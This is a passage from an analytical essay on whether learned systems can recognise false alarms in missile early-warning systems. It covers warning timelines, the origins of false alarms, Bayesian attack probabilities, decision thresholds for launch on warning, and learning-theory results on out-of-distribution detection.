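# Can learned systems recognise false alarms? World knowledge, sensor errors and the delegation of time-critical military decisions

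## How an attack warning is produced and what can go wrong with it

A missile early-warning system is the network of satellites, radars, computers and duty officers that a state uses to detect missiles flying towards it. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first systems during the Cold War to watch each other. These systems can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none, and a miss is a failure to report a real attack.

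People have caught some false alarms using knowledge that did not come from sensors. In 1983, a Soviet duty officer doubted a report of five American missiles partly because five seemed far too few for an attack (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Could a learned system, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out as rules, identify a false alarm in the same way at the right moment? Following a single warning from the sensor to the head of state helps show what that would take.

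### From a hot plume to a president

A rocket motor burns hot enough for an infrared satellite to detect its plume from orbit. Software separates the bright spot from the background and links successive sightings into a track, a path with a direction and a speed. It uses the track to estimate where the missile was launched and where it will land. If two satellites detect the same plume from different angles, the software can also locate it in three dimensions.

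The terms for these steps vary. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, reviews a 2011 manual of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it. STRATCOM divides the work into detection (distinguishing a launch from noise), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens anyone) and notification (telling the command centres). The U.S. Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, adds a last step, attack assessment, which means judging whether a detected launch or track is an attack, and of what kind. For North America, that judgement depends partly on the sensor data and partly on how the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and missile warning command, interprets them.

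Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, put minutes to the sequence for a Russian attack with intercontinental missiles:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume and sends the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Duty teams must report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and dial in advisors |
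| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult |
| 17–20 | The president decides and proves their identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and the silo-based missiles leave |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

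The duty teams have about three minutes between the first data and their first verdict. Sources disagree about how long the president has. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best to weigh the options, while Blair's schedule appears to allow seven. The two figures may be closer than they look, because a president who waited for the radars, which could take until minute 15, would have two minutes left before minute 17. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, subtracts the time that launching takes (two minutes for land-based missiles, twelve for submarines) from a flight of under thirty minutes. That leaves at most 28 minutes for warning and decision together with land-based missiles, and 18 with submarines.

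In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress commissioned, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) argue that officials would move back and forth between assessing the situation and drawing up responses, rather than follow a fixed sequence from warning to launch, and that a president can always decline to fire. They accept that in the most constrained cases there would be only minutes to decide.

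Submarine-launched missiles can shorten the warning time because they can be fired from much closer to their targets. Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders would get about seven or eight minutes of radar warning, a quarter to a third of what American leaders have. He interprets the state of Russia's satellite fleet as a sign that Moscow has given up using it to watch for launches worldwide. If so, radars would give the first warning of a launch at sea. If American leaders had only eight minutes, the warheads would arrive while officials in the sequence Blair describes were still connecting the president to the conference.

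The crew of a ship or an air-defence battery may have only minutes to respond. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 30 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second (a little under the speed of sound), the crew has 100 seconds before it arrives. An aircraft detected at 100 kilometres and flying at 250 metres a second leaves them just under seven minutes. They may have no second sensor to wait for and nobody senior to ask. Armed forces adjust their warning standards to the time available. For regional missile warning, Hayes reports, American commanders have adopted a policy of "assured" warning, which prioritises the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and openly accepts more false reports as a result. That policy is sensible when a false report sends soldiers into a shelter, but much worse when it causes a battery to fire on an airliner.

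### Launch on warning and the second sensor

Minutes matter so much in the nuclear case because of launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear weapons on the strength of a warning, before any enemy warhead has exploded. (American officials often say "launch under attack", and specialists argue over whether the two differ.) Early radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents, and infrared satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s. A 1968 history from the US bomber and missile command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), calls launch on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos. Planners wrote the option into the US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

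Chambers and colleagues stress that successive administrations have kept the option but made it policy not to rely on it. Submarines at sea would survive an attack, and bombers can take off. Only the missiles in silos can neither move nor hide, so Chambers and colleagues argue that a president would feel strong pressure to fire them only during a massive attack on American nuclear forces, which they consider extremely unlikely. This is a good argument about real attacks, but it is less reassuring about false alarms, because a computer error can make a massive attack appear on the screen as easily as a small one.

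The main technical safeguard is dual phenomenology, which means confirming a missile warning with two sensor types that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a plume to an infrared detector, but it produces no radar echo of a warhead. Chambers and colleagues describe two further checks. Analysts weigh the data against the international situation, and a conference then brings in other independent sources.

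Dual phenomenology has a timing problem. In Blair's table, officials notify the president between minutes 4 and 9, but the radars have nothing to report until minute 10 at the earliest, so the warning rests on infrared alone for the first third of the flight. The practice also depends on the two sources failing separately. A common cause is a single fault or phenomenon that misleads both sources at once, and modern data processing creates new places for one to occur. In China, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, interest in fusing data from different sensors, together with optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, may undermine the practice. Once software has merged infrared and radar data into a single verdict, the officer can no longer check one source against the other.

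Some checks also become weaker when they would matter most. In peacetime, American operators who send regional missile warnings must take two separate actions to release a message, such as pressing the button twice. Hayes notes that the site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis.

### Four origins of a false alarm

A broken component can cause a false warning. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made the American warning system display a Soviet attack. Chambers and colleagues cite this case and one other as reasons to take the risk seriously. A failure in the sensor itself or its electronics is called a sensor fault.

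Sometimes an alarm is false even though the system is working properly, because a natural phenomenon looks like a launch. STRATCOM says its operators must distinguish real events from background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Sunlight and clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

Test data and other false data can also enter the live feed. In 1979 the American warning system presented a test scenario of a Soviet attack as real. Chambers and colleagues add that an intruder could hack the system and inject false information. Similar confusion can affect launch orders. Blair wrote that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a genuine one.

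All these cases are sensor errors in the broad sense, since what the system reports differs from what is there. Space launches, research rockets and missile tests are different because the objects are real but harmless, and the sensors correctly detect their plumes and radar echoes. Hayes cites a figure of between six and twenty missiles in an uneventful shift at the American satellite control base in Colorado, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. Any mistake about these launches comes at discrimination, when a person or a machine decides what the launch is for.

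A second type of sensor therefore helps more with some false alarms than with others. It works well against glare and a fault in one satellite. It helps with test data only if the data enter the system before the two sources are combined, or if an officer telephones the radar site to ask what is on the screen. It does not help with a research rocket, because the radar will correctly confirm that a rocket is in the air.

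### Three kinds of knowledge from outside the sensor

World knowledge is knowledge from outside the sensor data. It comes in three kinds, and each can expose a different sort of error. The examples here are invented.

Historical knowledge covers past events, including the warning system's own record. Suppose a satellite reports a single launch from an empty steppe at sunset. The log lists three identical reports from that month, and no missile landed after any of them. An officer who knows this will suspect that the satellite is wrong again.

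Contextual knowledge covers politics, military doctrine, exercises and announced launches. For example, a radar might detect what looks like a single missile climbing from a neighbour's coast, when the neighbour had announced a week earlier that it would launch a weather satellite from there that morning.

Physical knowledge is about orbits, sunlight, heat and motion. For example, if a track moves 400 kilometres between two radar sweeps ten seconds apart, the object would have to be travelling at 40 kilometres a second. A long-range missile reaches about seven, so the track was not produced by a missile.

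The physical example is close to proof, since no enemy can change the laws of mechanics. The other two are weaker, and an enemy can exploit them. An attacker could announce a satellite launch as cover, or trip the same sensor every evening until the officers stop believing it. Contextual knowledge also gives people reason to doubt an alarm in a calm week, but during a crisis it makes a false alarm easier to believe. People also have to keep this knowledge up to date. Chambers and colleagues write that during the Cold War, watch teams across the US government tracked the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day, which gave later warnings a context. They judge that this practice has since declined.

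### Rule-based systems, learned systems and how much they may decide

A rule-based system follows rules that its designers wrote, such as "If the object matches an entry in the satellite catalogue, discard it." Armed forces have used such software in nuclear operations for decades, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. It can improve reliability where conditions are predictable, but it copes badly with situations that its designers did not anticipate. It can include world knowledge, but only what somebody thought of in advance.

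To build a learned system, engineers supply examples and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. Messmer worries that people find it hard to understand how neural networks, the most common kind, reach a decision and cannot necessarily reproduce that decision. However, a trained network can return the same answer to the same input every time if engineers have frozen it. Explaining the answer is harder, because nobody can read off the condition that produced it, as they could if the system followed written rules. Messmer also points out that there is little data from nuclear crises to train on.

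In this debate, "learned system" can mean a narrow classifier of sensor data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also sees a use for AI in detecting odd patterns in sensor readings that point to failing equipment. Such a classifier may learn a good deal of physical knowledge from its examples, but it cannot take account of a neighbour's announcement of a satellite launch unless that announcement is one of its inputs. Agahi's main reservation is that judging whether a launch is a genuine threat requires political and military context that AI systems may lack.

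The other kind of system is a general model trained on text and images, such as a large language model. Its training data may well include accounts of the aurora, launch notices and histories of past false alarms, so missing context is less of a concern. But a model that has learned a fact may still fail to use it, and only experiments can show whether such models apply the right fact to a strange warning.

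How much the answer matters depends on delegation, which means letting a system's output take effect without a person who has the time and information to refuse it. In the most limited form, software deletes tracks it classifies as noise. With more delegation, it can label tracks as missile, aircraft or satellite, rank them by urgency, or recommend a response. At the highest levels, it may fire once a person approves (a person "in the loop"), fire unless a supervisor stops it ("on the loop"), or fire without human involvement.

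The levels of delegation are less distinct than they look. At the lower end, when filtering software deletes a track, no operator sees it, so nobody reviews the decision even if the track was a real threat. At the upper end, a person may have final authority only formally. Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system had to approve each shot in 2003, but they still brought down two friendly aircraft because they relied on wrong radar classifications. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators partly blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite visible evidence against it.

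### The question

A program that dismissed every warning of a nuclear attack as a false alarm would have been right every time so far, but it would be worthless because it would also dismiss a real attack. Chambers and colleagues worry both that a president might launch in response to a false warning and that a president might lack the confidence to act on a true one until it is too late. Horowitz and colleagues recall the old "always-never" dilemma of nuclear forces, which must always be ready to launch but must never launch by accident. STRATCOM's manual treats both false reports and missed events as failures. It allows operators to adjust the balance between them, but states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

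World knowledge has to help a system reject a rare false alarm without also rejecting a real attack. An officer who expects a real attack to use hundreds of missiles would correctly dismiss a false warning of five, but would also dismiss a real attack that used five.

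## The probability that an alarm is real

When an alarm sounds, the duty officer needs to know how likely it is that an attack is under way. Engineers who have tested the sensor can say how often it reports an attack when there is one and how often it does so when there is none. To calculate the probability of an attack from these rates, the officer also needs the base rate, which is how likely an attack is without taking the alarm into account.

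Bayes' rule connects these quantities. Let A stand for an attack, N for no attack and E for the evidence, such as an alarm, and read P(A|E) as "the probability of A given E". There are two ways to write the probability that A and E are both true, P(A|E) × P(E) and P(E|A) × P(A), and they must be equal. The same goes for N. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for N removes P(E) and leaves:

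P(A|E) / P(N|E) = [P(A) / P(N)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|N)]

The left side is the odds of an attack after the evidence. (Odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of one in five.) It equals the odds before the evidence times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. Each further piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio.

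### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a country suffers one real attack per 1,000 years, and that its infrared satellites detect 99% of attacks and produce one false alarm a year.

A year has 17,520 half-hours, so the chance that an attack begins in any one of them is about one in 17.5 million. The chance of an alarm is 99% if an attack begins and one in 17,520 if no attack begins. An alarm is therefore about 17,300 times more likely if an attack has begun than if one hasn't. This is very strong evidence, but it raises the odds of an attack to only about one in 1,000. The half-hour cancels out, so any other short interval gives the same result. Counting alarms is a quicker way to reach it, since in 1,000 years officers would see about 1,000 false alarms and one real one.

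With a radar that also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms only 0.1% of the satellites' false alarms, confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 990 and raises the probability of an attack to about 50%. In a crisis that makes an attack 100 times more likely, the probability is 9% after the satellite alarm alone and 99% after the radar confirms it.

| Evidence | Calm year | Crisis | Crisis, only five missiles reported |
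|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared alarm alone | 0.1% | 9% | 0.25% |
| Infrared alarm and independent radar confirmation | 50% | 99% | 71% |
| Infrared alarm and radar confirmation, with 10% false confirmation from common causes | 1% | 50% | 2.4% |

Real figures are scarce. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American records from 1977 to 1983. In those years, officers held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year, about 1,000 in all, in response to a first sign of attack from one sensor system. Six alarms reached the next level, usually because a different type of sensor seemed to confirm them. *The probability of accidental nuclear war* (Marsh, 1985) also counts six false alarms at NORAD, all between 1978 and 1980.

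If a real attack came once every 1,000 years, those rates would mean that about seven in a million low-level alarms were real. A second-level alarm would have about a 0.1% chance of being real, no higher than the single satellite alarm in the example. The calculation is rough, and the data are old. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has not released false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

### When one cause misleads both sensors

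The rise from 0.1% to 50% depends on the radar making its mistakes independently of the satellites. Suppose instead that one false alarm in ten comes from a common cause, such as false data that reach both displays. The radar then seems to confirm about 10% of false alarms instead of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation drops from 990 to about 10, and the calm-year probability drops from 50% to 1%. Even a radar that never made a mistake of its own would leave the ratio at 10, because the common cause would still be there. The ratio can come close to 990 only if common causes account for far fewer than one false alarm in 1,000.

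It can be hard to tell how many separate sources there are. American regional and strategic warning are formally separate systems, but Hayes points out that they share some infrared satellites and ground stations. An officer who took a regional report as confirmation of a strategic one might be counting the same satellite twice. The model for intelligence analysts in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) avoids this by treating dependent sources as a single source. It also updates that source's credibility with each new report, and so reassesses its earlier reports.

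Common causes matter much less when the radar detects nothing. In the example, a radar that should be able to detect the missiles misses them in 1% of real attacks and correctly shows nothing in at least 90% of false alarms. An empty screen therefore divides the odds of a real attack by about 90 to 100, and the probability that the crisis alarm is real falls from 9% to about 0.1%, with or without the common cause. However, the officer must wait until the missiles should be in the radar's view, and must be sure that the enemy has not jammed or destroyed the radar.

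### Only five missiles

Now suppose the satellites report only five missiles. The officer believes that 40% of false alarms look like this but only 1% of real attacks would, because an enemy who started a nuclear war would try to destroy as many weapons as possible at once. The report is 40 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, so the officer divides the odds of an attack by 40. In a crisis, the probability that an alarm from the satellites alone is real drops from 9% to 0.25%. The Soviet duty officer of 1983 used this kind of clue.

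With independent radar confirmation the figure only drops from 99% to 71%, so the clue cannot outweigh two good sensors. (This assumes that false alarms which fool both sensors show five missiles as often as other false alarms do.)

An enemy who knew about this reasoning could defeat it by opening with a small strike, perhaps against the radars or the command posts. If 40% of real attacks began with five missiles, a report of five missiles would be equally likely in a real attack and a false alarm, so it would not help officers tell them apart. The true probabilities would again be 9% and 99%, but officers who still trusted the old ratio would calculate 0.25% and 71%. They would have no record of nuclear attacks from which to discover the mistake. Even without such deception, analysts could disagree about the enemy's doctrine. If 5% of attacks would begin this way instead of 1%, the probability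 that the satellite alarm alone is real would be 1.2%, about five times the original estimate.

Somebody has to supply both the base rate and the 40-to-1 ratio, because the sensor provides neither. An infrared image of five bright spots contains no information about how often countries attack each other or how many missiles they would use.

The base rate is easy to overlook with a learned system. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms, its output incorporates an even chance of attack. An output of 99% for a new alarm then means that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 99. In the example's calm year, about one in 1,000 alarms is real, so the correct probability is 9%. Engineers can correct for this only if somebody gives them a base rate.

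According to Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, which was analysts' view of how likely an attack was. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair saw a danger that high tension and a false alarm from one sensor might convince NORAD of a Soviet attack. In the example, that combination gives only a 9% probability that the alarm is real. In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it, so an ordinary fault could have counted as evidence of war.

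### How certain is certain enough

Suppose the officer now has a probability, p, that the alarm is real. Whether to act on it depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If C(false) is the harm from acting on a false alarm and C(miss) is the harm from ignoring a real attack, the expected harm is (1 − p) × C(false) from acting and p × C(miss) from not acting. Acting is better when the odds of an attack, p / (1 − p), exceed C(false) / C(miss).

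If failing to shelter from a real missile is 10,000 times worse than spending an unnecessary hour underground, soldiers should run to a shelter whenever the probability that an alarm is real exceeds 0.01%. The probability that a single alarm in a calm year is real easily exceeds that threshold, which supports the policy of "assured" regional warning. Hayes contrasts that policy with strategic warning, for which STRATCOM's manual leaves "little room for error".

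The ratio is reversed for the decision to launch nuclear missiles. Suppose that launching against a country that has not attacked is 100 times worse than failing to launch in time during a real attack. Failing to launch is less bad because the submarines would survive and could still retaliate. The odds of an attack would then have to exceed 100 to 1 to justify a launch. The strongest case in the table, two independent sensors in a crisis, gives odds of 98 to 1, just under that threshold.

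Launch on warning makes both false alarms and missed attacks more harmful. A country that intends to wait for the first explosions can respond to an alarm by sending crews to their stations and moving its leaders, and can undo both an hour later. If it intends to fire on warning, a false alarm can start a nuclear war. Missing a real attack also does more harm to a country that depends on missiles it must either fire or lose. Leaders who think they would lose nearly everything by waiting will launch at a lower probability of attack, even though the consequences of acting on a false alarm are worse.

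The policy also affects how much evidence leaders have. Barrett and colleagues define launch on warning as requiring a report from one type of sensor, and launch under attack as requiring reports from two. Their best guess is that Russian leaders facing intercontinental missiles would have 16 minutes to decide if they required one type and 11 if they required two. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries require two types in calm periods but accept one in a crisis. In the worked example, this change would lower the probability that an alarm is real from 50% to 9%, because the crisis multiplies the odds by 100 but the missing radar report would have multiplied them by 990. If false alarms in the two sensors often share a cause, the radar report adds less evidence, and the crisis alarm is the more credible one.

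Marsh modelled the two policies for the American system and found that accidental nuclear war was not very probable with launch under attack, but significantly more likely with launch on warning. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies, including waiting for the first impact, and argued that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning information is. In practice, officials use terms such as "high confidence" more than ratios. Under NORAD's old formula, high confidence meant that enough sources agreed, but they can agree even when an alarm is probably false.

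### What a clean record can prove

Whether testing can show that a system's worst failures are rare enough to ignore depends on the number of trials. Suppose a system fails with probability r in each independent trial. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest r compatible with no failures at the usual 95% confidence level, which is about 3/n when r is small.

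Barrett and colleagues use the exact form of this calculation to check their own model. By their count, the United States and Russia had gone 37 years with similar warning systems and no inadvertent nuclear war, meaning one started by a country that wrongly believed it was under attack. That record gives an upper bound of 8% a year on the probability of such a war. They concede that many readers will find this too high to be of much use. To lower the bound to one failure per 1,000 years, a system would need about 3,000 years without a failure.

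Running many copies of a system at once builds up operating time faster. A hundred identical computers running for 30 years would give 3,000 machine-years, which is good evidence about chips that wear out at random but poor evidence about a software flaw, because all the copies have the same flaw and may fail on the same day. Every major update also changes the system, so earlier years count for less.

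The same arithmetic applies to the second sensor. Engineers would need to observe about 3,000 false alarms without a single false confirmation to establish that it wrongly confirms fewer than one in 1,000. At the American false-alarm rate from 1977 to 1983, this would take about 21 years. If the six alarms that reached the second level count as false confirmations, the American system failed this test.

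Simulation gets around the shortage of time because engineers can generate a million attacks in an afternoon, including mass attacks that no sensor has ever recorded, and combine them with cloud, jamming and broken satellites. They can find programming errors, compare designs and measure how often a system misses the attacks they have imagined. But a million simulated years without a failure bound the failure rate only in the simulated world. The simulation will not produce sunlight reflecting off high cloud at a particular angle, or a training tape in the wrong machine, unless someone has included it. A learned system trained on the same simulations would have the same gap unless it could cope with inputs unlike any it had seen, and whether it could is a question for learning theory.

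Leaving out scenarios tends to make the estimated risk too low. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which Congress requested, therefore advises analysts to include every class of scenario they can think of. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their model may understate the overall risk because it leaves out many ways of failing.

### Models of warning and their critics

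Barrett and colleagues built their model as a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must occur together to cause an accident. In its main branch, a false alarm occurs, officers pass it up to the national leaders, and the leaders decide to launch. The model assumes that false alarms arrive at random at a constant average rate. Because most of the inputs are uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

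The median estimate was a 0.9% chance per year of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never launch in calm periods cut the mean risk by about half. The other half came from periods of crisis, which were assumed to make up less than 0.2% of the time.

Some of these numbers reflect a lack of data more than knowledge of the danger. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm so serious that a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. For events that have never happened, they start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely and then update on the available cases, so one case without a launch leaves an average launch probability of one in three. If they assume fewer past false alarms, they also have fewer cases in which officers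 rejected one, which raises the estimated chance that officers will pass the next one on. This cancels part of the benefit of having fewer false alarms.

The model is more useful for comparing policies, since the estimates being compared share the same doubtful inputs. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaving more time to resolve an alarm, the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

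Blum and Paté-Cornell worked on a slower problem, whether an analyst should issue a warning now or wait for more information. They applied their model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. After 26 November, American listeners heard nothing from the Japanese aircraft carriers, and some reported no sign of movement. But the carriers would probably have kept silent on their way to Hawaii, while the Americans expected plenty of radio traffic if the carriers were near Japan's Pacific island bases. The silence was therefore evidence that the carriers were heading for Hawaii rather than staying near those bases, and it had a likelihood ratio like any other evidence.

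Blum and Paté-Cornell put considerable effort into reconstructing a case whose outcome they knew. One part of the model took 103 judgements, and another would have taken about 776 more if they had not replaced most of them with a formula. They also assume that a crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never truly false. That assumption may be reasonable for the Pacific in 1941, but it makes the model a poor fit for a nuclear false alarm, where there may be no attack coming.

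The most common objection to these models is that nobody knows the base rate. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) mentions guesses for the annual probability of nuclear war that range from 1% to 0.01% and beyond. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, considers all the published estimates to be of questionable validity because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis, though he thinks trying to estimate the risk can still be instructive. The National Academies committee found so little direct evidence that it called the policy relevance of an overall risk estimate unclear, but it saw value in using risk analysis to compare specific options.

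Defenders of Bayesian methods reply that scarce data are the reason to use them. *What Are the Odds* (2013) rejects classical statistics as "woefully inadequate" when there are so few cases, and the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends Bayesian approaches for combining limited statistics with expert opinion and other knowledge. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* takes its base rates from deaths in past wars, but they still depend on which curve is fitted to those deaths. Researchers often fit a power law, which cannot serve as a base rate if its total probability is infinite. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* accepts that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" and treats uncertainty about them as a separate problem.

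Uncertainty about the base rate matters more when two sensors report an attack than when only one does. If the base rate in the worked example is between one attack in 100 years and one in 10,000, a single satellite alarm in a calm year has between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of being real, which is too low to justify launching missiles. With two independent sensors, the range is 91% to 9%. An officer who gave equal weight to rates of one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 years would put the probability of a real attack at 78% after a two-sensor alarm, almost entirely because of the highest rate.

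## What a learned system can infer about an input it has never seen

No archive of warning data contains a nuclear missile attack or a fault that has yet to happen. For a learned system, both would be out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from its training data. Learning theorists have found that whether a system can recognise such inputs depends heavily on what its designers can assume about them in advance.

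### The formal problem

Let D(in) be the probability distribution of familiar inputs, from which all the training samples come. In use, the system also receives inputs from a second distribution, D(out), which nobody has sampled:

D = (1 − α) × D(in) + α × D(out)

Here α is the share of unfamiliar inputs, another base rate that is usually unknown. A detector either accepts an input as familiar or rejects it as unfamiliar. Its risk is the probability of a mistake:

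R = (1 − α) × R(in) + α × R(out)

R(in) is the proportion of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, and R(out) is the proportion of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 10%, so a useful detector must have a lower risk than that.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some training procedure, given enough familiar samples, brings the risk arbitrarily close to the lowest that the chosen family of detectors can reach. The same procedure must work for every pair of distributions, one of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs, that the theory allows. They prove that if the theory allows all pairs, the problem is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice about what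 to reject.

The difficulty arises when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. For example, the same faint infrared spot could come from sunlit cloud, which is in the records, or from a new missile, which is not. Whether to accept such spots depends on how common each source is, and samples of cloud contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues express this as a "linear condition", which requires the lowest achievable R to equal (1 − α) times the lowest achievable R(in) plus α times the lowest achievable R(out). A single detector would have to match both the best detector for familiar inputs alone and the best detector for unfamiliar inputs alone. Accepting everything makes R(in) zero and rejecting everything makes R(out) zero, but no detector can achieve both where the distributions overlap.

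Fang and colleagues prove a further impossibility theorem that holds even when the inputs never overlap. It has three conditions. For every input, the family must include a detector that rejects it. There must be no limit on how many different inputs a detector may accept. The family must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that its members can divide in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this last condition, which is what makes learning possible in ordinary classification. Fang and colleagues find similar obstacles when detectors are scored on how well they rank inputs by familiarity, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

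Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection can succeed. For a standard type of neural network, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but even a patch of 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 10^240 possible versions. If the familiar data can come from only a finite list of distributions, detection is learnable when, for each one, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible risk whichever unfamiliar distribution accompanies it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

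### Why a gap of known size helps

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic, partly because they accept a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability. This standard requires the procedure to stop eventually with an accurate detector, but the number of samples it needs depends on the distribution, so engineers cannot calculate it beforehand. Under uniform learnability, they can calculate in advance how many samples will be enough for a given accuracy on any of the allowed distributions. Only uniform learnability would let an armed force work out, before buying a system, how long it must collect data.

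Even the weaker form is sometimes impossible to achieve when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide. Roughly, the proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, familiar brightness readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only fault gives a reading of 2. In the second, normal operation never produces readings in one extremely narrow band between 0 and 1, and a fault always produces one exact reading inside that band. If the band is narrow enough, the training samples will almost certainly look the same in both worlds.

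In the second world, a detector makes a mistake every time the fault occurs and it accepts the reading. To keep its risk there at or below λ, it can accept that reading with probability at most λ/α. The band could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the same limit applies to every reading in that range. In the first world, the detector therefore rejects at least 1 − λ/α of the familiar inputs, and its risk is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). This risk can be no more than λ only if λ is at least α(1 − α). If one input in ten is unfamiliar (α = 0.1), the best possible guarantee is 9%, hardly better than the 10% risk of accepting everything.

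Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions and ask which of them rescue detection:

| What the designers know in advance | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | No | No |
| At least a known distance separates them | Yes | Only with a known limit on how far the familiar inputs spread |
| They never coincide, and one of the two probability densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Only with a known limit on how far the familiar inputs spread |
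| They never coincide, and everything between two familiar inputs is also familiar (with two or more features) | No | No |
| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs do not pile up on points or edges | Yes | No |

If it is known that no unfamiliar input lies within distance τ of a familiar one, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training sample. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and with more samples it will accept more of the familiar region. Smoothness also helps, because if the density of unfamiliar inputs is zero at a familiar point and cannot rise suddenly, few unfamiliar inputs can be close by.

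The number of samples needed can still be enormous. By Garov and Chaudhuri's formula, about 900,000 samples are enough to limit the risk to 1% with 99% confidence when there are two features and familiar inputs are spread over a region ten times as wide as the gap. With ten features, the formula gives more than 10^21. These are upper limits for the worst case, and real data often cluster in ways that make the task easier.

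They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem for cases where the allowed distributions are so varied that arbitrarily large sets of inputs could divide into familiar and unfamiliar in any way, with probability free to shift within each group. If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no number of samples fixed in advance can guarantee a risk below α or (1 − α)/2, whichever is smaller. This is because any sample will miss some familiar inputs, and nothing distinguishes these from the unfamiliar ones. When one input in ten is unfamiliar, the guaranteed risk can't be lower than 10%, which a detector could achieve without any training by accepting everything.

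### Where the assumptions could come from

Each of these positive results assumes a restriction on what the world can produce. The training samples cannot supply that restriction because they contain only familiar inputs, but world knowledge could. This is an interpretation, since the theorems are about distributions in general, not warning systems.

Physical knowledge gives the firmest restrictions. It puts a wide gap between real missile tracks and a faulty track that appears to move at 40 kilometres a second, even if the records contain no such fault. Contextual knowledge can also suggest a gap, such as between a mass attack and a report of five missiles, but an enemy can close it by launching only a few missiles. The guarantee depends on the assumption being correct. If designers overestimate τ, they draw the balls too large and the detector may accept inputs it should reject.

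The impossibility results apply to any procedure that works from samples alone, including a person who has only the sensor records. On this reading, the Soviet duty officer of 1983 had an advantage because he had other information. A learned system with the same information could have the same advantage if it applied the right restriction to the alarm it was assessing.

### Unfamiliar inputs and their causes

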